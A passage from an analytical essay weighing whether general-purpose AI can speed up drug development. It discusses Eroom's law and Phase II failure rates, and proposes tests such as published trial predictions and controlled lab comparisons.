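*What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* treats Eroom's law as a trend that AI could help break. It cites how quickly Insilico found its lung drug, but Insilico saved that time before human trials, and most earlier gains in drug research also came before that stage.

Santoro draws the opposite conclusion from the industry's economics. He argues that AI has made the cheap part of drug development cheaper, and that investors should look for companies trying to reduce failures in Phases II and III. Amodei mentions that the economist Tyler Cowen and the journalist Matt Yglesias have raised the broader concern that social obstacles and the need for real-world data might leave even very intelligent AI with little to add, though Amodei doubts that either fully holds this view.

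Shaywitz and his co-authors adapt the economist Robert Solow's 1987 remark about computers to ask why AI is visible everywhere in the drug industry except in its productivity statistics. US productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s, so the precedent is less gloomy than it sounds. Amodei himself acknowledged in 2026 that AI companies "haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world," according to Transformer.

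### Evidence that would settle the question

The most useful figure would be the Phase II success rate of drugs whose targets AI chose, compared with that of similar drugs developed without AI. If AI raised the rate from 34% to 50%, a study would need about 150 drugs in each group to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Jayatunga and colleagues had only ten AI-discovered drugs with Phase II results. Santoro expected the first real evidence from Phase III by the end of 2026, but Recursion's leading drug won't start its Phase III trial until the second half of 2027.

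A quicker test would be for AI developers to publish predictions of trial results before the trials end. Many Phase II trials finish every year, so a few years of predictions would show whether a system can tell good drugs from bad ones better than existing methods. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) similarly recommends that regulators test models used to support approval against patients' outcomes, not only against other models.

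Laboratories could also test the claimed difference directly by giving an AI agent and an ordinary search algorithm the same robots and budget, but letting only the agent change the assay. An independent group would then check both sets of hits in a more realistic test that neither system had access to. If the agent's hits did better, its freedom to change the assay would be the likely reason. If both sets did equally well, the agent would so far have cost more without improving the search.

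Amodei's forecast implies that about ten major new biological techniques should start to appear each year instead of one. Scientists would notice this long before it affected drug approvals, although they might disagree about which techniques counted as major. Skeptics would have a stronger case if, over the next several years, AI produced many more drug candidates and Phase I successes but the Phase II success rate did not change.
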